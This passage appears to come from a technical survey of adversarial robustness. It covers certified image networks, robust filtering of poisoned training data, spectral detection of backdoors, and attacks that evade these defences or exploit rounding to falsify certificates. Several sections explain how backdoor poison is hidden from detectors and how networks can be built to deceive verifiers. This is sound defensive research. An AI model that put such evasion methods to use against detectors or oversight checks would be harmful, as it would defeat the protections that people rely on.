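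A strict certificate also has to allow for any remaining error, including rounding error. The largest network multiplies by an orthogonal matrix 96 times. If each multiplication stretched lengths by 0.1%, the true limit on L would be 1.10 instead of 1, and the certified radii would have to be about 9% smaller.

The network must also combine information from different parts of the picture. Most image networks do this with convolutions, which replace each value by a weighted sum of its neighbours, but this can reduce length. For example, averaging neighbouring pairs turns a row of alternating +1s and −1s into zeros. Instead of using convolutions, LipNeXt moves a sixteenth of the values at each position one step up, and equal shares one step down, left and right. Values that leave one edge re-enter at the opposite edge. The matrices mix the values at each position before and after the move,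 so information spreads across the picture over many blocks.

Shifting values changes only their order, so it preserves length exactly. Hu and colleagues also state a theorem that the only single-channel convolutions that preserve length are shifts, with or without a change of sign. Their proof has a gap, and the theorem fails for very small images. For example, in a row of three values that wraps around at the ends, the weights 2/3, 2/3 and −1/3 also preserve length. The theorem holds once the image is about twice as wide as the convolution's window. The certificates don't depend on the theorem, because they only need shifts to preserve length.

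Without the shifts, a CIFAR-10 version's accuracy on unaltered pictures fell from 85.0% to 62.2%. LipNeXt also replaces the ReLU, which turns both −1 and −3 into 0. The replacement takes the absolute value of three quarters of the numbers and leaves the rest unchanged, so −1 and −3 remain 2 apart.

### Accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

The CIFAR-10 results below use ℓ2 radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255, or about 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42. The last row is for a network also trained on generated images.

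| Network | Parameters | Unaltered pictures | Certified at 0.14 | At 0.28 | At 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL (2022) | 136 million | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| BRONet (2025) | 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| LipNeXt, more data | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

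Without extra data, the larger LipNeXt was more accurate than the smaller one on unaltered images but did worse at the two larger radii. Hu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting on a small dataset, and adding generated images largely solved the problem.

An ℓ2 radius of 0.42 covers every ℓ∞ change up to just under two brightness levels on CIFAR-10. The best LipNeXt therefore has a certified accuracy of at least 55.8% against such changes. The network trained with interval bounds had a certified accuracy of 66.04% against changes of up to two levels, but its verifier could take up to 1,000 seconds per picture, whereas LipNeXt needs one forward pass. LipNeXt was also about nine points more accurate on unaltered pictures, though it used extra data.

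On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained a separate network for each radius.

| Network | Parameters | Trained for 0.14: unaltered | Certified at 0.14 | Trained for 1: unaltered | Certified at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 45.6% | 35.0% | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| BRONet, more data | 86 million | 52.3% | 40.7% | Not given | Not given |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 55.9% | 40.3% | 40.2% | 21.1% |
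| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0% | 41.2% | 41.0% | 22.4% |

At radius 1, the gain over LiResNet is large, at eight points. At radius 0.14, the largest LipNeXt is only half a point ahead of BRONet, which has about a twenty-fifth of the parameters but used generated images. Both radii are small for images of this size, since a change of length 1, spread evenly, alters each pixel value by only about two thirds of a brightness level.

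Larger networks continued to do better, but slowly. On a subset of 400 ImageNet classes, making the network four times as wide gave it 16 times as many parameters and raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Doubling the depth from 64 to 128 blocks brought no improvement.

### What the guarantee costs

Even the largest LipNeXt classifies only 57.0% of unaltered ImageNet pictures correctly, compared with 78.8% for the leading adversarially trained network and 91.0% for the best ordinary one. Its certified accuracy at radius 1 is 22.4%, while the first smoothed networks reached 37% in 2019. LipNeXt's proofs have no chance of error and take a single pass, but they cover fewer pictures. That pass is slower than one through a small network because it uses two billion parameters.

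Unlike smoothing, the method also requires a network whose designer controlled every layer from the start. Standard transformers don't qualify, because their attention layers multiply quantities that both depend on the input. The output can change faster and faster as the input grows, as x² does, so no single constant bounds its rate of change for all inputs. Pixel values are bounded, so some constant is valid for images, but it may be too large to be useful. Researchers have built transformers with modified attention to control this growth, but Brau and colleagues know of none certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

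## Poisoned training data and the statistical filter

The defences described so far protect a network against altered inputs. An attacker who can add to the training data can also attack the network through that data, because datasets are often too large to check by hand. Statisticians have a filter that provably limits the influence of corrupted data, even in thousands of dimensions. It works because corrupted points that look ordinary individually can still stand out as a group.

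### Ordinary one by one, conspicuous together

Suppose a dataset contains a million points of 10,000 numbers each, with every number drawn independently from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A typical point then lies √10,000, or 100, from the mean, and almost all points lie between 97 and 103 from it. An attacker replaces 5% of the points with new ones exactly 100 from the mean, all in one direction that the defender doesn't know.

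Checking points one at a time can't find the bad ones. Each is about as far from the mean as a clean point is, and along a random direction both kinds lie only about 1 from the mean. A bad point is 100 standard deviations out along the hidden direction, but every clean point is also about 100 out along the direction from the mean to that point. Together, however, the bad points move the average by 0.05 × 100 = 5. Without them, it would be within about 0.1 of the true mean.

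Taking the median of each number doesn't help. An attacker who controls 5% of the values can move a single median by only about 0.066, but if the hidden direction involves all 10,000 numbers, these shifts combine to 0.066 × √10,000, or about 6.6, which is larger than the shift in the average. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, explain that most natural generalisations of the median have this problem. The Tukey median avoids it by taking every direction into account, but is NP-hard to compute in general.

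The variance along the hidden direction gives the attack away. It rises from 1 to

$$0.95\times1+0.05\times0.95\times100^2\approx476.$$

The defender can compute the direction instead of guessing it. The top eigenvalue of the data's covariance matrix is the largest variance along any direction, and the corresponding eigenvector points along that direction. A computer can find both quickly. With a million clean points, chance alone would raise the top eigenvalue to only about 1.21.

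An attacker can't avoid this by being subtle without also doing less damage. If a share ρ of the points moves the average by t, those points must lie about t/ρ out on average, so they add roughly

$$\rho\left(\frac t\rho\right)^2=\frac{t^2}{\rho}$$

to the variance. To keep this below 0.5, an attacker with 5% of the data can move the average by only about 0.16. If the attacker places the bad points in random directions instead, the defender may be unable to tell them from clean ones, but their effects mostly cancel. In this example they would move the average by about 0.02.

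### The filter and its guarantee

In *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical*, Diakonikolas, Li and colleagues (2017) turned this idea into a practical algorithm. It computes the average and the covariance matrix of the data. If the top eigenvalue of the matrix is close to what clean data would produce, it returns the average. Otherwise, it measures how far each point lies from the average along the top eigenvector and looks for a distance beyond which there are far more points than clean data would produce. It deletes the points beyond that distance and starts again.

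In the example, the clean points cluster around −5 along the hidden direction and the bad points lie at 95, so one round removes all the bad points. An attacker who uses several directions forces the filter to run more rounds. The filter may also delete clean points, but Diakonikolas and Kane prove that, for normally distributed data, it can be designed so that fewer than a third of the points deleted in each round are clean.

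For clean data with a known covariance and tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the error of the final average is at most a constant times

$$\rho\sqrt{\ln(1/\rho)}.$$

This is 0.087 for ρ = 5% and doesn't depend on the number of dimensions. The theorem leaves the constant unspecified and holds with a probability of at least 90%. No method can reduce the error below a constant times ρ, however much data there is, because an attacker can make two distributions with slightly different means look identical. *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (2016), which introduced the filter, points out that it can delete planted points but can't restore clean ones that the attacker removed.

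The theorem also requires the clean points to be independent and the defender to know roughly what fraction ρ of the data is corrupt. The number of points must be at least about n/ρ², where n is the number of dimensions. In the example, that is 4 million points, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. If the defender knows only that the clean data's variance is at most σ² in every direction, the guarantee weakens to a constant times σ√ρ, and σ√ρ is 0.22σ when 5% of the data is corrupt. *All-In-One Robust Estimator of the Gaussian Mean* (2020) describes a method that works without an estimate of ρ, as long as ρ is below about 28%.

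Diakonikolas and colleagues tested the filter on artificial data with 100 to 400 dimensions, 10% of it corrupt. Its error was almost as low as that from averaging only the clean points, while the errors of simpler methods grew with the dimension. They had to tune the thresholds first, because a direct implementation of the theory removed no outliers in many realistic cases.

They also tested a version of the filter for estimating covariances on genetic data from 1,387 Europeans. Plotted along its two directions of greatest variance, the original data forms a rough map of Europe. Adding a small number of fake points destroyed the map, and the filter largely restored it. But a rare, genuine group can look just like corrupted data, and the filter also removed data from some real people from Eastern Europe and from Turkey, which had only four people in the dataset.

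### Finding backdoors in a network's features

A backdoor attack is a form of data poisoning that teaches a network to respond to a secret mark. The attacker might add pictures of planes with one altered pixel to the training set and label them as birds. The trained network classifies ordinary pictures correctly but labels most planes that have the altered pixel as birds.

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, used the top eigenvector to find such pictures. This failed on the raw pixels, because ordinary pictures vary far too much for one altered pixel to stand out. But a network trained on the poisoned data learns to amplify the mark, because the mark predicts the label so well. So they trained a network on all the data and recorded its internal activity for every picture in a class. They scored each picture by the squared distance of its activity from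 the class average along the top eigenvector, deleted the highest-scoring pictures and trained a new network on the rest. They deleted one and a half times the assumed number of poisoned pictures from each class, so they always lost some clean ones too.

The table shows the two hardest of eight attacks on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training pictures per class. Success is the share of marked test pictures that the network assigned to the attacker's class.

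| Attack | Poisoned pictures added | Success before filtering | Poisoned pictures left | Success after retraining | Same pictures, clean network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planes labelled as birds | 250 | 74.2% | 57 | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| Planes labelled as birds | 500 | 89.8% | 7 | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Cars labelled as cats | 250 | 83.3% | 24 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Cars labelled as cats | 500 | 92.0% | 0 | 0.0% | 0.1% |

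In the other six attacks, the filter left at most ten poisoned pictures, and accuracy on ordinary pictures stayed at 92% to 93%. The filter also worked when Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into a single, more varied class.

Their theory guarantees a clear separation if the average poisoned picture and the average clean one are at least σ√(6/ρ) apart in the network's features, where ρ is the poisoned share of the class and σ² bounds the variance of each group in every direction. This distance is 11σ when 5% of the class is poisoned and 24σ when 1% is. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The published figures suggest that the poisoned cars were only about 5.6σ from the clean cats, less than the roughly 8σ needed for the guarantee at that share, but the filter still found them all.

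Poison is harder to find when it makes up a smaller share of the training data, and it can be just as harmful. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) reports attacks on models of program code that succeeded every time with only 1% of the data poisoned.

### Attacks that hide the shared direction

Tran and colleagues argued that an undetectable attack would have to prevent training from producing this signature, and later attackers found ways to weaken it. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes poisoned pictures that were hard to separate from clean ones in the network's features. From a set of 800 pictures, 100 of them poisoned, the spectral signatures method flagged 135, but for most pairs of classes none of the flagged pictures were poisoned, even though the defender knew which class to inspect.

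Other attackers add the mark to some pictures without changing their labels. The mark alone no longer determines the label, so the network combines it with other evidence, and the poisoned pictures become harder to separate from the clean ones. *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) compared defences against such attacks, using as few poisoned pictures as each attack needed. The table gives the share of poisoned pictures that each defence found. The last four rows show attacks designed to avoid separation.

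| Pictures and attack | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE | Confusion training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BadNet | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, Trojan | 18.0% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, Adap-Blend | 51.6% | 90.2% | 96.2% |
| CIFAR-10, Adap-Patch | 1.1% | 77.8% | 96.0% |
| Traffic signs, Adap-Blend | 43.4% | 0% | 98.3% |
| Traffic signs, Adap-Patch | 64.7% | 0% | 94.2% |

After spectral signatures had cleaned the CIFAR-10 data, the Adap-Patch backdoor still worked 99.8% of the time.

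SPECTRE first rescales the features so that clean data would vary equally in every direction, which makes a small group of outliers easier to see. This requires a robust estimate of the clean data's covariance. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) shows that rescaling by the ordinary covariance, which includes the poisoned data, can hide the attack completely. In the example with 10,000 dimensions, this would divide the hidden direction's variance of 476 by 476, leaving it with the same variance as every other direction.

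Qi and colleagues' confusion training trains a network on the suspect data and a small set of trusted pictures with random labels, rather than looking for a shared direction. The random labels stop the network from learning what ordinary objects look like, but it can still learn the link between the mark and the attacker's class. The pictures whose labels it still predicts correctly are therefore probably poisoned. For CIFAR-10, the method needs between 250 and 2,000 trusted pictures. There is no proof that it works against every attack, so a better attack could defeat it.

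### A certificate from separate models

The filter's theorem bounds the error of an average, but not the number of labels that a poisoned network gets wrong. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) provides a guarantee for predicted labels by splitting the training data into separate parts, training one model on each and combining the models' votes. Each example's content alone determines its part, so adding or removing one example changes only one part and at most one vote.

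Each changed vote can reduce the winner's lead by two. If 60 of 100 models vote for "cat" and 30 for "dog", the attacker must change 15 votes to produce a tie. Up to 14 insertions or deletions therefore cannot change the answer, or up to 15 if ties go to "cat". Altering an existing example counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion. The guarantee holds whichever examples the attacker chooses, and it is certain as long as training always gives the same model for the same data.

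The table gives the number of changes that the vote provably withstands on at least half of the test pictures. The figures for labels come from a variant that assumes the pictures have not been altered. Each of its models trains on all the pictures but uses the labels from only one part of the training data.

| Dataset | Pictures inserted or deleted | Labels changed |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | More than 500 | More than 600 |
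| German traffic signs | 20 | 176 |
| CIFAR-10 | 9 | More than 300 |

Nine pictures are 0.018% of the CIFAR-10 training set, far fewer than the 250 in a typical backdoor attack. Splitting the training set into more parts allows a larger lead but gives each model fewer pictures to learn from. To withstand 500 insertions, the winning class would need a lead of about 1,000 votes. That would require at least 1,000 models, each trained on at most 50 of the 50,000 pictures on average, or five per class.

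*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) extends the method by letting the parts overlap in a controlled way. Better voting schemes may not improve the defence much further. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that voting is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence if its models learn from as little data as possible. This argument depends on an unproved conjecture.

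For backdoors, the certificate covers only the poisoned training data. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the defence works only if the mark does not fool models trained on clean data. A mark that works as an ordinary adversarial perturbation would still succeed.

### Certifying poisoned data and the trigger together

Rose and Oprea (2026) developed a more general certificate in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*. The certificate sets separate limits on how many training examples the attacker may alter, how far each may move, whether its label may change, and how far the test input may move. Like randomised smoothing, it relies on a vote under random noise, here among models that each train on a small random sample of the data with noise added. The test input also receives noise.

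An attack changes the probability distribution of these noisy datasets and inputs. An f-divergence measures the difference between the original distribution P and the altered one P′:

$$D_f(P'\,\|\,P)=\mathbb E_P\left[f\left(\frac{P'}{P}\right)\right],$$

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0, so that the divergence is zero if nothing changes. A small divergence means that no attack within the limits can change the vote much, whatever the training method. The framework computes a bound on the divergence for each kind of noise and combines the results, so researchers don't need a new proof for each combination of attack and defence.

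The simplest such measure is the total variation distance, the largest change in the probability of any outcome. Suppose each model trains on k examples, the noise has standard deviation σ, and the attacker may move each altered example by an ℓ2 distance of c but can't alter the test input. The total variation is then at most

$$\sum_{s=0}^{k}\Pr[s\text{ altered examples in the sample}]\left(2\Phi\left(\frac{c\sqrt s}{2\sigma}\right)-1\right).$$

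With k = 50, σ = 0.5, c = 1 and 1% of the data altered, about 60% of the samples contain no altered example. The sum is 0.285, so a class with more than 78.5% of the vote is certain to keep its lead. Without noise, the sum would be 0.395 and the class would need more than 89.5%. Rose and Oprea get tighter results with other divergences.

The test used a version of MNIST with only two digits, and the attacker could move both the altered training pictures and the test picture by an ℓ2 distance of 1. With 2% of the training data altered, certified accuracy stayed above 45%, while that of an earlier method that adds noise without sampling had dropped to zero. This is a clear improvement but not yet useful protection, because a program that ignores its training data and always answers with the same digit would be immune to poisoning and right about half the time.

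The advantage of limiting how far each example can move also disappears quickly. On the full MNIST collection, the certificate for a distance of 2 was hardly better than the one for unlimited changes. Adding noise to the labels improved on plain sampling only for two-class tasks. The method also takes a lot of computation. Rose and Oprea trained 10,000 models for each MNIST task and 1,000 for each CIFAR-10 task, and every prediction requires a vote among them.

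### Many corrupted examples or a single altered input

Poisoning usually needs many examples that teach the network the same thing, and the filter detects this repetition. In the dataset of a million points, a single bad point adds only 0.01 to the variance along its own direction, exactly as much as a clean point at the same distance. But 50 bad points in the same direction would raise the top eigenvalue from about 1.21 to about 1.5.

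An attacker who alters inputs to a finished network needs only one success, so a run-time detector may see only one attacked input. The attacker can also compute a new perturbation for each image, so several attacked inputs need not share a direction. Batching inputs helps only if enough of them are attacks.

This limits the filter in the role that Guo and colleagues suggest for it, where it would sit in the network's last layer, find the direction with the highest eigenvalue and remove it from the data in real time. Once the filter has found a backdoor's direction in the training data, checking a new input against that direction takes very little computation and could catch pictures that carry the same mark. But a new perturbation can point in any other direction, and the theorem about averages gives no guarantee for the label of a single input.

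## The dispute over how much security a certificate gives

Unlike the poisoning filter, a robustness certificate gives a guarantee for a single input. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* that this guarantee may provide "more security theater than actual security". They accept the proofs but worry that users will expect protection the proofs don't give.

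### A certificate for the input received

A deployed system computes a certificate around the input it receives, without access to the true label, and an attacker may already have altered that input. The predicted label must be correct for the certified radius r to be a safe distance from the nearest adversarial example, as researchers often describe it. If an attacker has altered a picture of a dog so that it lies deep in the region classified as "frog", the certificate guarantees that the prediction stays "frog" for every input within r of the altered picture.

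Cullen and colleagues give the example of a classifier that ignores its input and always gives the same class a probability of 75%. With noise of σ = 0.5, the smoothing formula certifies every picture at a radius of 0.34, yet on ten equally common classes the classifier is right only 10% of the time. Published certified accuracy would reveal this failure, but a user without labels can't check for it.

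They conclude that a certificate can't show whether someone has attacked the input, which is correct. They also argue that the only reliable information a user can act on is the absence of a certificate, and this goes too far. Distance is the same in both directions, so if the received picture x′ has a certificate of radius r, then

$$\|x-x'\|\le r\ \Longrightarrow\ F(x)=F(x'),$$

where x is the original picture and F(x) is the label the model gives it. An attacker who changed the original by at most r cannot have changed the answer.

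Suppose a picture of a stop sign lies 1.0 from a flat boundary, beyond which the model labels pictures "speed limit". An attacker moves it 0.4 towards the boundary. The system receives the altered picture, now 0.6 from the boundary, and labels it "stop" with a certificate of 0.6. The attacker's change was smaller than 0.6, so the model must give the original picture the same label.

If the original lies only 0.3 from the boundary and the attacker moves it 0.9 straight across, the altered picture ends up 0.6 beyond the boundary. The system labels it "speed limit", again with a certificate of 0.6. The certificate is true, because every picture within 0.6 of the altered one gets that label, but it doesn't cover the original, which is 0.9 away.

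The user sees a radius of 0.6 in both cases. The certificate does not show whether the model's answer to the original input was right or whether the attacker stayed within r. If both are true, the answer is right.

A service can therefore reject every input it can't certify against the largest change its operators expect, much like the detector in Tramèr's converse. Attackers who stay within that limit then can't change an answer, but the service also rejects many ordinary pictures.

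### Wrong answers with large certificates

*Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) describes the Shadow Attack, which produces wrong answers with large certificates. The attack penalises features that would make the change to an image conspicuous, such as abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, large average shifts in a colour, and different changes to red, green and blue, but it doesn't limit the length of the change. The resulting change looks like soft light and shade.

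Such changes can have a large ℓ2 norm and still be hard to see. Darkening a whole image by ten brightness levels changes it by an ℓ2 distance of 2.2 on CIFAR-10 and 15.2 on ImageNet. Both exceed 1.91, the largest radius that smoothing with σ = 0.5 usually certifies.

The attack on randomised smoothing adjusts a picture until most of its noisy copies get the same wrong label. It succeeded on every picture tested when it could change the three colour channels separately, and on 98.5% when it could only lighten or darken pixels. The table gives the average certified radius.

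| Pictures | σ | Natural pictures | Attacked pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

On CIFAR-10, the attacked images had larger certificates than natural ones at every noise level. On ImageNet, their certificates were clearly smaller at the two higher noise levels, but Ghiasi and colleagues tried only ten target classes there, so a longer search might find attacked images with larger certificates.

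They also attacked networks trained with interval bounds for an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The larger networks certified the correct label for about 29% of natural images and a wrong label for about 33% of attacked ones. If attackers can exceed the budget, then, a certificate from these networks is no sign that the label is right.

The paper gives no average length for the changes, but whenever the model had labelled the original correctly, the change must have been longer than the certified radius. Ghiasi and colleagues agree that the certificates remain technically correct, but they refute the assumption that a change outside the certified ball would be visible. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026), a paper on building certified networks, acknowledges that high certified accuracy in the ℓ∞ norm doesn't generally guarantee robustness to other kinds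 of change, or to the same changes on very different kinds of picture.

### When rounding breaks the proof

The reasoning above assumes that the certificate is true of the network in use, but rounding errors can make the certificate false. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) used these errors to find inputs that contradicted a verifier's claims about an already trained network.

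*Getting a-Round Guarantees* (Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein, 2022) found violations of certificates for unaltered test pictures. Its attack moves a picture straight towards the boundary by the certified radius, then tries thousands of neighbouring values that differ only in their last digits. For one network, a verifier wrongly certified 1,531 of 9,671 handwritten digits, or 15.8%. For linear classifiers that separate two digits, the attack's success rate reached 23%. Also allowing for rounding in the measured length of the change reduced this rate to at most 0.16%. Most of these violations are therefore at the very edge of the certified ball and are of almost no use to an attacker.

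The rounding error depends on the model and the data, so subtracting a small safety margin from the radius doesn't reliably fix the problem. Jin and colleagues describe a linear classifier for which a margin of 0.1 was too small. They instead compute a lower and an upper bound at each step of the calculation, round the lower one down and the upper one up, and report the lower bound on the radius. On random linear classifiers, this reduced the attack's success rate from about 50% to zero.

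Randomised smoothing can fail by much more. When a computer adds noise to a number and rounds the sum, the last digits retain traces of the original. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, wrote a one-line classifier that tests for traces of the value 210/255. All 100,000 noisy copies of that value passed, which gave a certified radius of 1.26. Only 46% of the noisy copies of 0 passed, so the majority vote there gave the other class, even though 0 is 0.82 from 210/255 and therefore within the certified radius.

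Voráček and Hein used the same trick on pictures to construct a two-class classifier. It had 100% certified accuracy at radius 3 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures, yet every one of those pictures had an adversarial example within a distance of 1. They warn that a company that knew the test pictures could use such a classifier to cheat an official test.

Their repair draws whole brightness levels directly from a rounded normal distribution, so the computer never adds noise to the picture's numbers. It raised the time to certify a CIFAR-10 picture from 9.82 seconds to 9.87 when the program reused the same noise for all pictures, and to 31.7 seconds when it drew new noise each time. Certified accuracy hardly changed for the ordinary networks they tested, which suggests that the usual certificates for such networks were about right. Reusing noise carries a risk, because an attacker who learned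 it could look for pictures on which that draw is misleading.

Rounding errors can undermine certificates based on a Lipschitz constant, either when a program computes the constant or when the network runs. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes an older program that computed a constant of 0 for a network with tiny weights, which implies that no change to the input, however large, could alter the network's answer. The paper's own certifier avoids this error by calculating with exact fractions.

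Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, showed that a certifier can issue false certificates even if it computes with exact fractions, because the network still rounds. On three normally trained networks, false certificates turned up only at radii of about 0.000002 or less. A search on ordinary test images at the usual radii found none.

Murray then altered the networks as a dishonest supplier might. In the digit network, Murray added a million to every value in the last hidden layer and cancelled the effect in the next layer. In exact arithmetic, this changes almost nothing. But in 32-bit arithmetic, numbers near a million are spaced 0.0625 apart, so a hidden value of 0.30 becomes 0.3125. The altered network was still 98.33% accurate, and the certifier approved 9,549 of 10,000 test pictures at radius 0.3. At least 24 of those certificates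 were false. On CIFAR-10, the same alteration produced at least 370 false certificates, or 7.9% of those issued.

Murray's repair calculates how far rounding could shift the network's outputs anywhere within the certified ball, and requires that much extra margin. It takes milliseconds per picture and rejected every certificate that the searches had refuted. Murray tested it only on fully connected networks.

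To deceive verifiers, Szász and colleagues built networks whose behaviour depends on the machine that runs them. One was 98.11% accurate when a graphics processor handled ten pictures at a time but 0.11% accurate when it handled one at a time, because the order of the additions changed. Interval bounds can cover such behaviour if the machine always performs the same operations in the same order and the verifier copies that order and its rounding exactly. Rounding is therefore mainly a danger when the buyer can't trust the network's supplier, and several kinds of certificate now have a practical repair.

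### Changes that a norm ball leaves out

Even a flawless certificate covers only the kind of change it describes. Cullen and colleagues point out that the usual certificates translate poorly between norms and are unlikely to cover rotations and shifts. For example, if a 224 by 224 pixel image is white on the left and black on the right, shifting the edge by one pixel changes 672 colour values by the full brightness range. That change has an ℓ2 length of about 26, so a certificate of radius 1 or 2 does not cover it.

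Stickers also fall far outside these balls. A sticker that covers 2% of such a picture and changes each number beneath it by half the brightness range has an ℓ2 length of about 27. An attacker can print one and attach it to a traffic sign without access to the car's computer.

How well this works on real cars is less clear. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested published attacks on four commercial car models, using stickers meant to hide stop signs and 25 mph signs. Of 30 combinations of attack, sign and car, 28 had no effect. Some attacks worked every time against a particular function of a particular car, but the overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers.

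Wang and colleagues found a likely reason. Once a car has recognised a sign, it keeps the sign in memory until it has driven past, so a hiding attack has to succeed at every moment when the car could recognise the sign. If a sticker has an independent 90% chance of working at each of 20 such moments, it has only a 12% chance of hiding the sign throughout. An attack that makes a false sign appear has to succeed only once, so an independent 10% chance at each of 20 moments gives it an 88% chance of success.

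Some physical attacks don't involve a label. According to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026), researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. A self-driving car with two cameras underestimated the distance to part of the vehicle by enough to trigger braking. Regular patterns such as fences can cause the same error without an attacker.

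Norm balls are therefore a poor description of what attackers can do to a road sign. They fit better where an attacker can alter a digital file and needs the change to go unnoticed, but even there they leave out some changes that people wouldn't notice, such as those made by the Shadow Attack.

### A certificate for stickers

Researchers can also define a certificate in terms of the real threat. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) does this for an attacker who can make any change to one square region anywhere in a picture. It covers parts of the picture with blank masks, chosen so that at least one completely hides the square, wherever it is.

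The defence first classifies the picture under each mask. If all the labels agree, it returns that label. Otherwise, for each label that differs from the majority, it adds every possible second mask, one at a time, to the masked picture that produced that label. If the label stays the same under every second mask, the defence returns it. If no such label does, it returns the majority label.

The proof requires only that the network label the unaltered picture correctly under every pair of masks. Let M be a mask that hides the attacker's square. Under M, the square has no effect, so the label stays correct when any second mask is added. Under any other first mask, the square may produce a wrong label, but adding M restores the correct one, so a wrong label always changes under at least one second mask. If the majority label were wrong, the defence would instead return the correct label from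 M, because it differs from the majority and stays the same under every second mask. The final answer is therefore correct whatever the attacker puts in the square.

On ImageNet, this defence was 83.9% accurate on unaltered pictures and had a certified accuracy of 62.1% against squares covering 2% of the picture. This guarantee is far more useful against stickers than any norm-ball guarantee, and the defence works with any classifier.

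The result doesn't carry over to traffic signs without further training. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a certified accuracy of only 4.8% for a normally trained ResNet50. The square patches covered 2.4% of the picture and the masks almost 9%, which can hide the digits on a speed-limit sign.

Saxena and colleagues then trained the network on signs covered by pairs of the defence's own masks, with extra weight on masks near the centre. Certified accuracy rose to 60.0%, but with the defence running, accuracy on unaltered signs fell from 96.1% to 93.7%. Certifying a picture takes 666 forward passes, one for each single mask or pair from a set of 36. They tested 2,000 pictures and added all the squares digitally, so the figures don't include the effects of printing, lighting or viewing angle.

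The objection about the received input also applies here. Xiang and colleagues certify labelled test pictures and state that they don't aim to guarantee the answer for individual pictures in use. But the argument from symmetry applies too. If all 666 masked versions of a received picture get the same label, the original must also get that label, because the two pictures differ only within one square. A sticker that fools the network will usually cause some masked versions to get different labels, so this check tends to leave attacked pictures without a certificate. *MRCert* (2026) proposes a masking method intended to certify pictures that already carry a patch.

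### What a limited guarantee is worth

Cullen and colleagues add that certificates can help attackers. If a picture has a certificate of radius 0.5, an attacker knows that no change shorter than 0.5 will work and can start searching beyond that radius. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) describes an attack that uses this information, which found the smallest adversarial change 74% more often than comparable attacks and reduced the median length by more than 10%. The guarantee still holds because these changes lie outside the certified radius, but smaller changes are harder to notice.

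For this reason, Cullen and colleagues recommend showing certificates only to trusted users. This would do little against an attacker who has a copy of the model and can compute the certificates directly.

They also recommend that researchers compare the time and memory that different certificates require, test them on data closer to real uses, and explain what a radius means for the data in question. Depending on the data, the region within a radius of 2 around a certified input might contain many other ordinary inputs or none. They call for certificates that cover more kinds of attack and model, and for shared, audited code like that of OpenDP, an open project for privacy software. They advise organisations to treat a certificate as one part of their security, alongside measures such as human review.

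Defenders of certificates reply that a limited guarantee is still an improvement. Xiang and colleagues see certified defences as a step towards ending the arms race between attackers and defenders. No future attack that uses a single square of the stated size can push accuracy on the same test pictures below their certified 62.1%. Defences without a proof have no guaranteed minimum, as the failure of thermometer encoding showed. A certificate also forces the attacker to use a larger or different kind of change, which may be harder to carry out.

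Cullen and colleagues accept that partial protection has value, but expect the word "guarantee" to make users neglect other precautions. They support this prediction mainly by analogy with privacy guarantees, and did not measure how users of certified models behave. If they are right, the remedy is to state the norm, the radius and the share of inputs covered whenever a product advertises a certificate.
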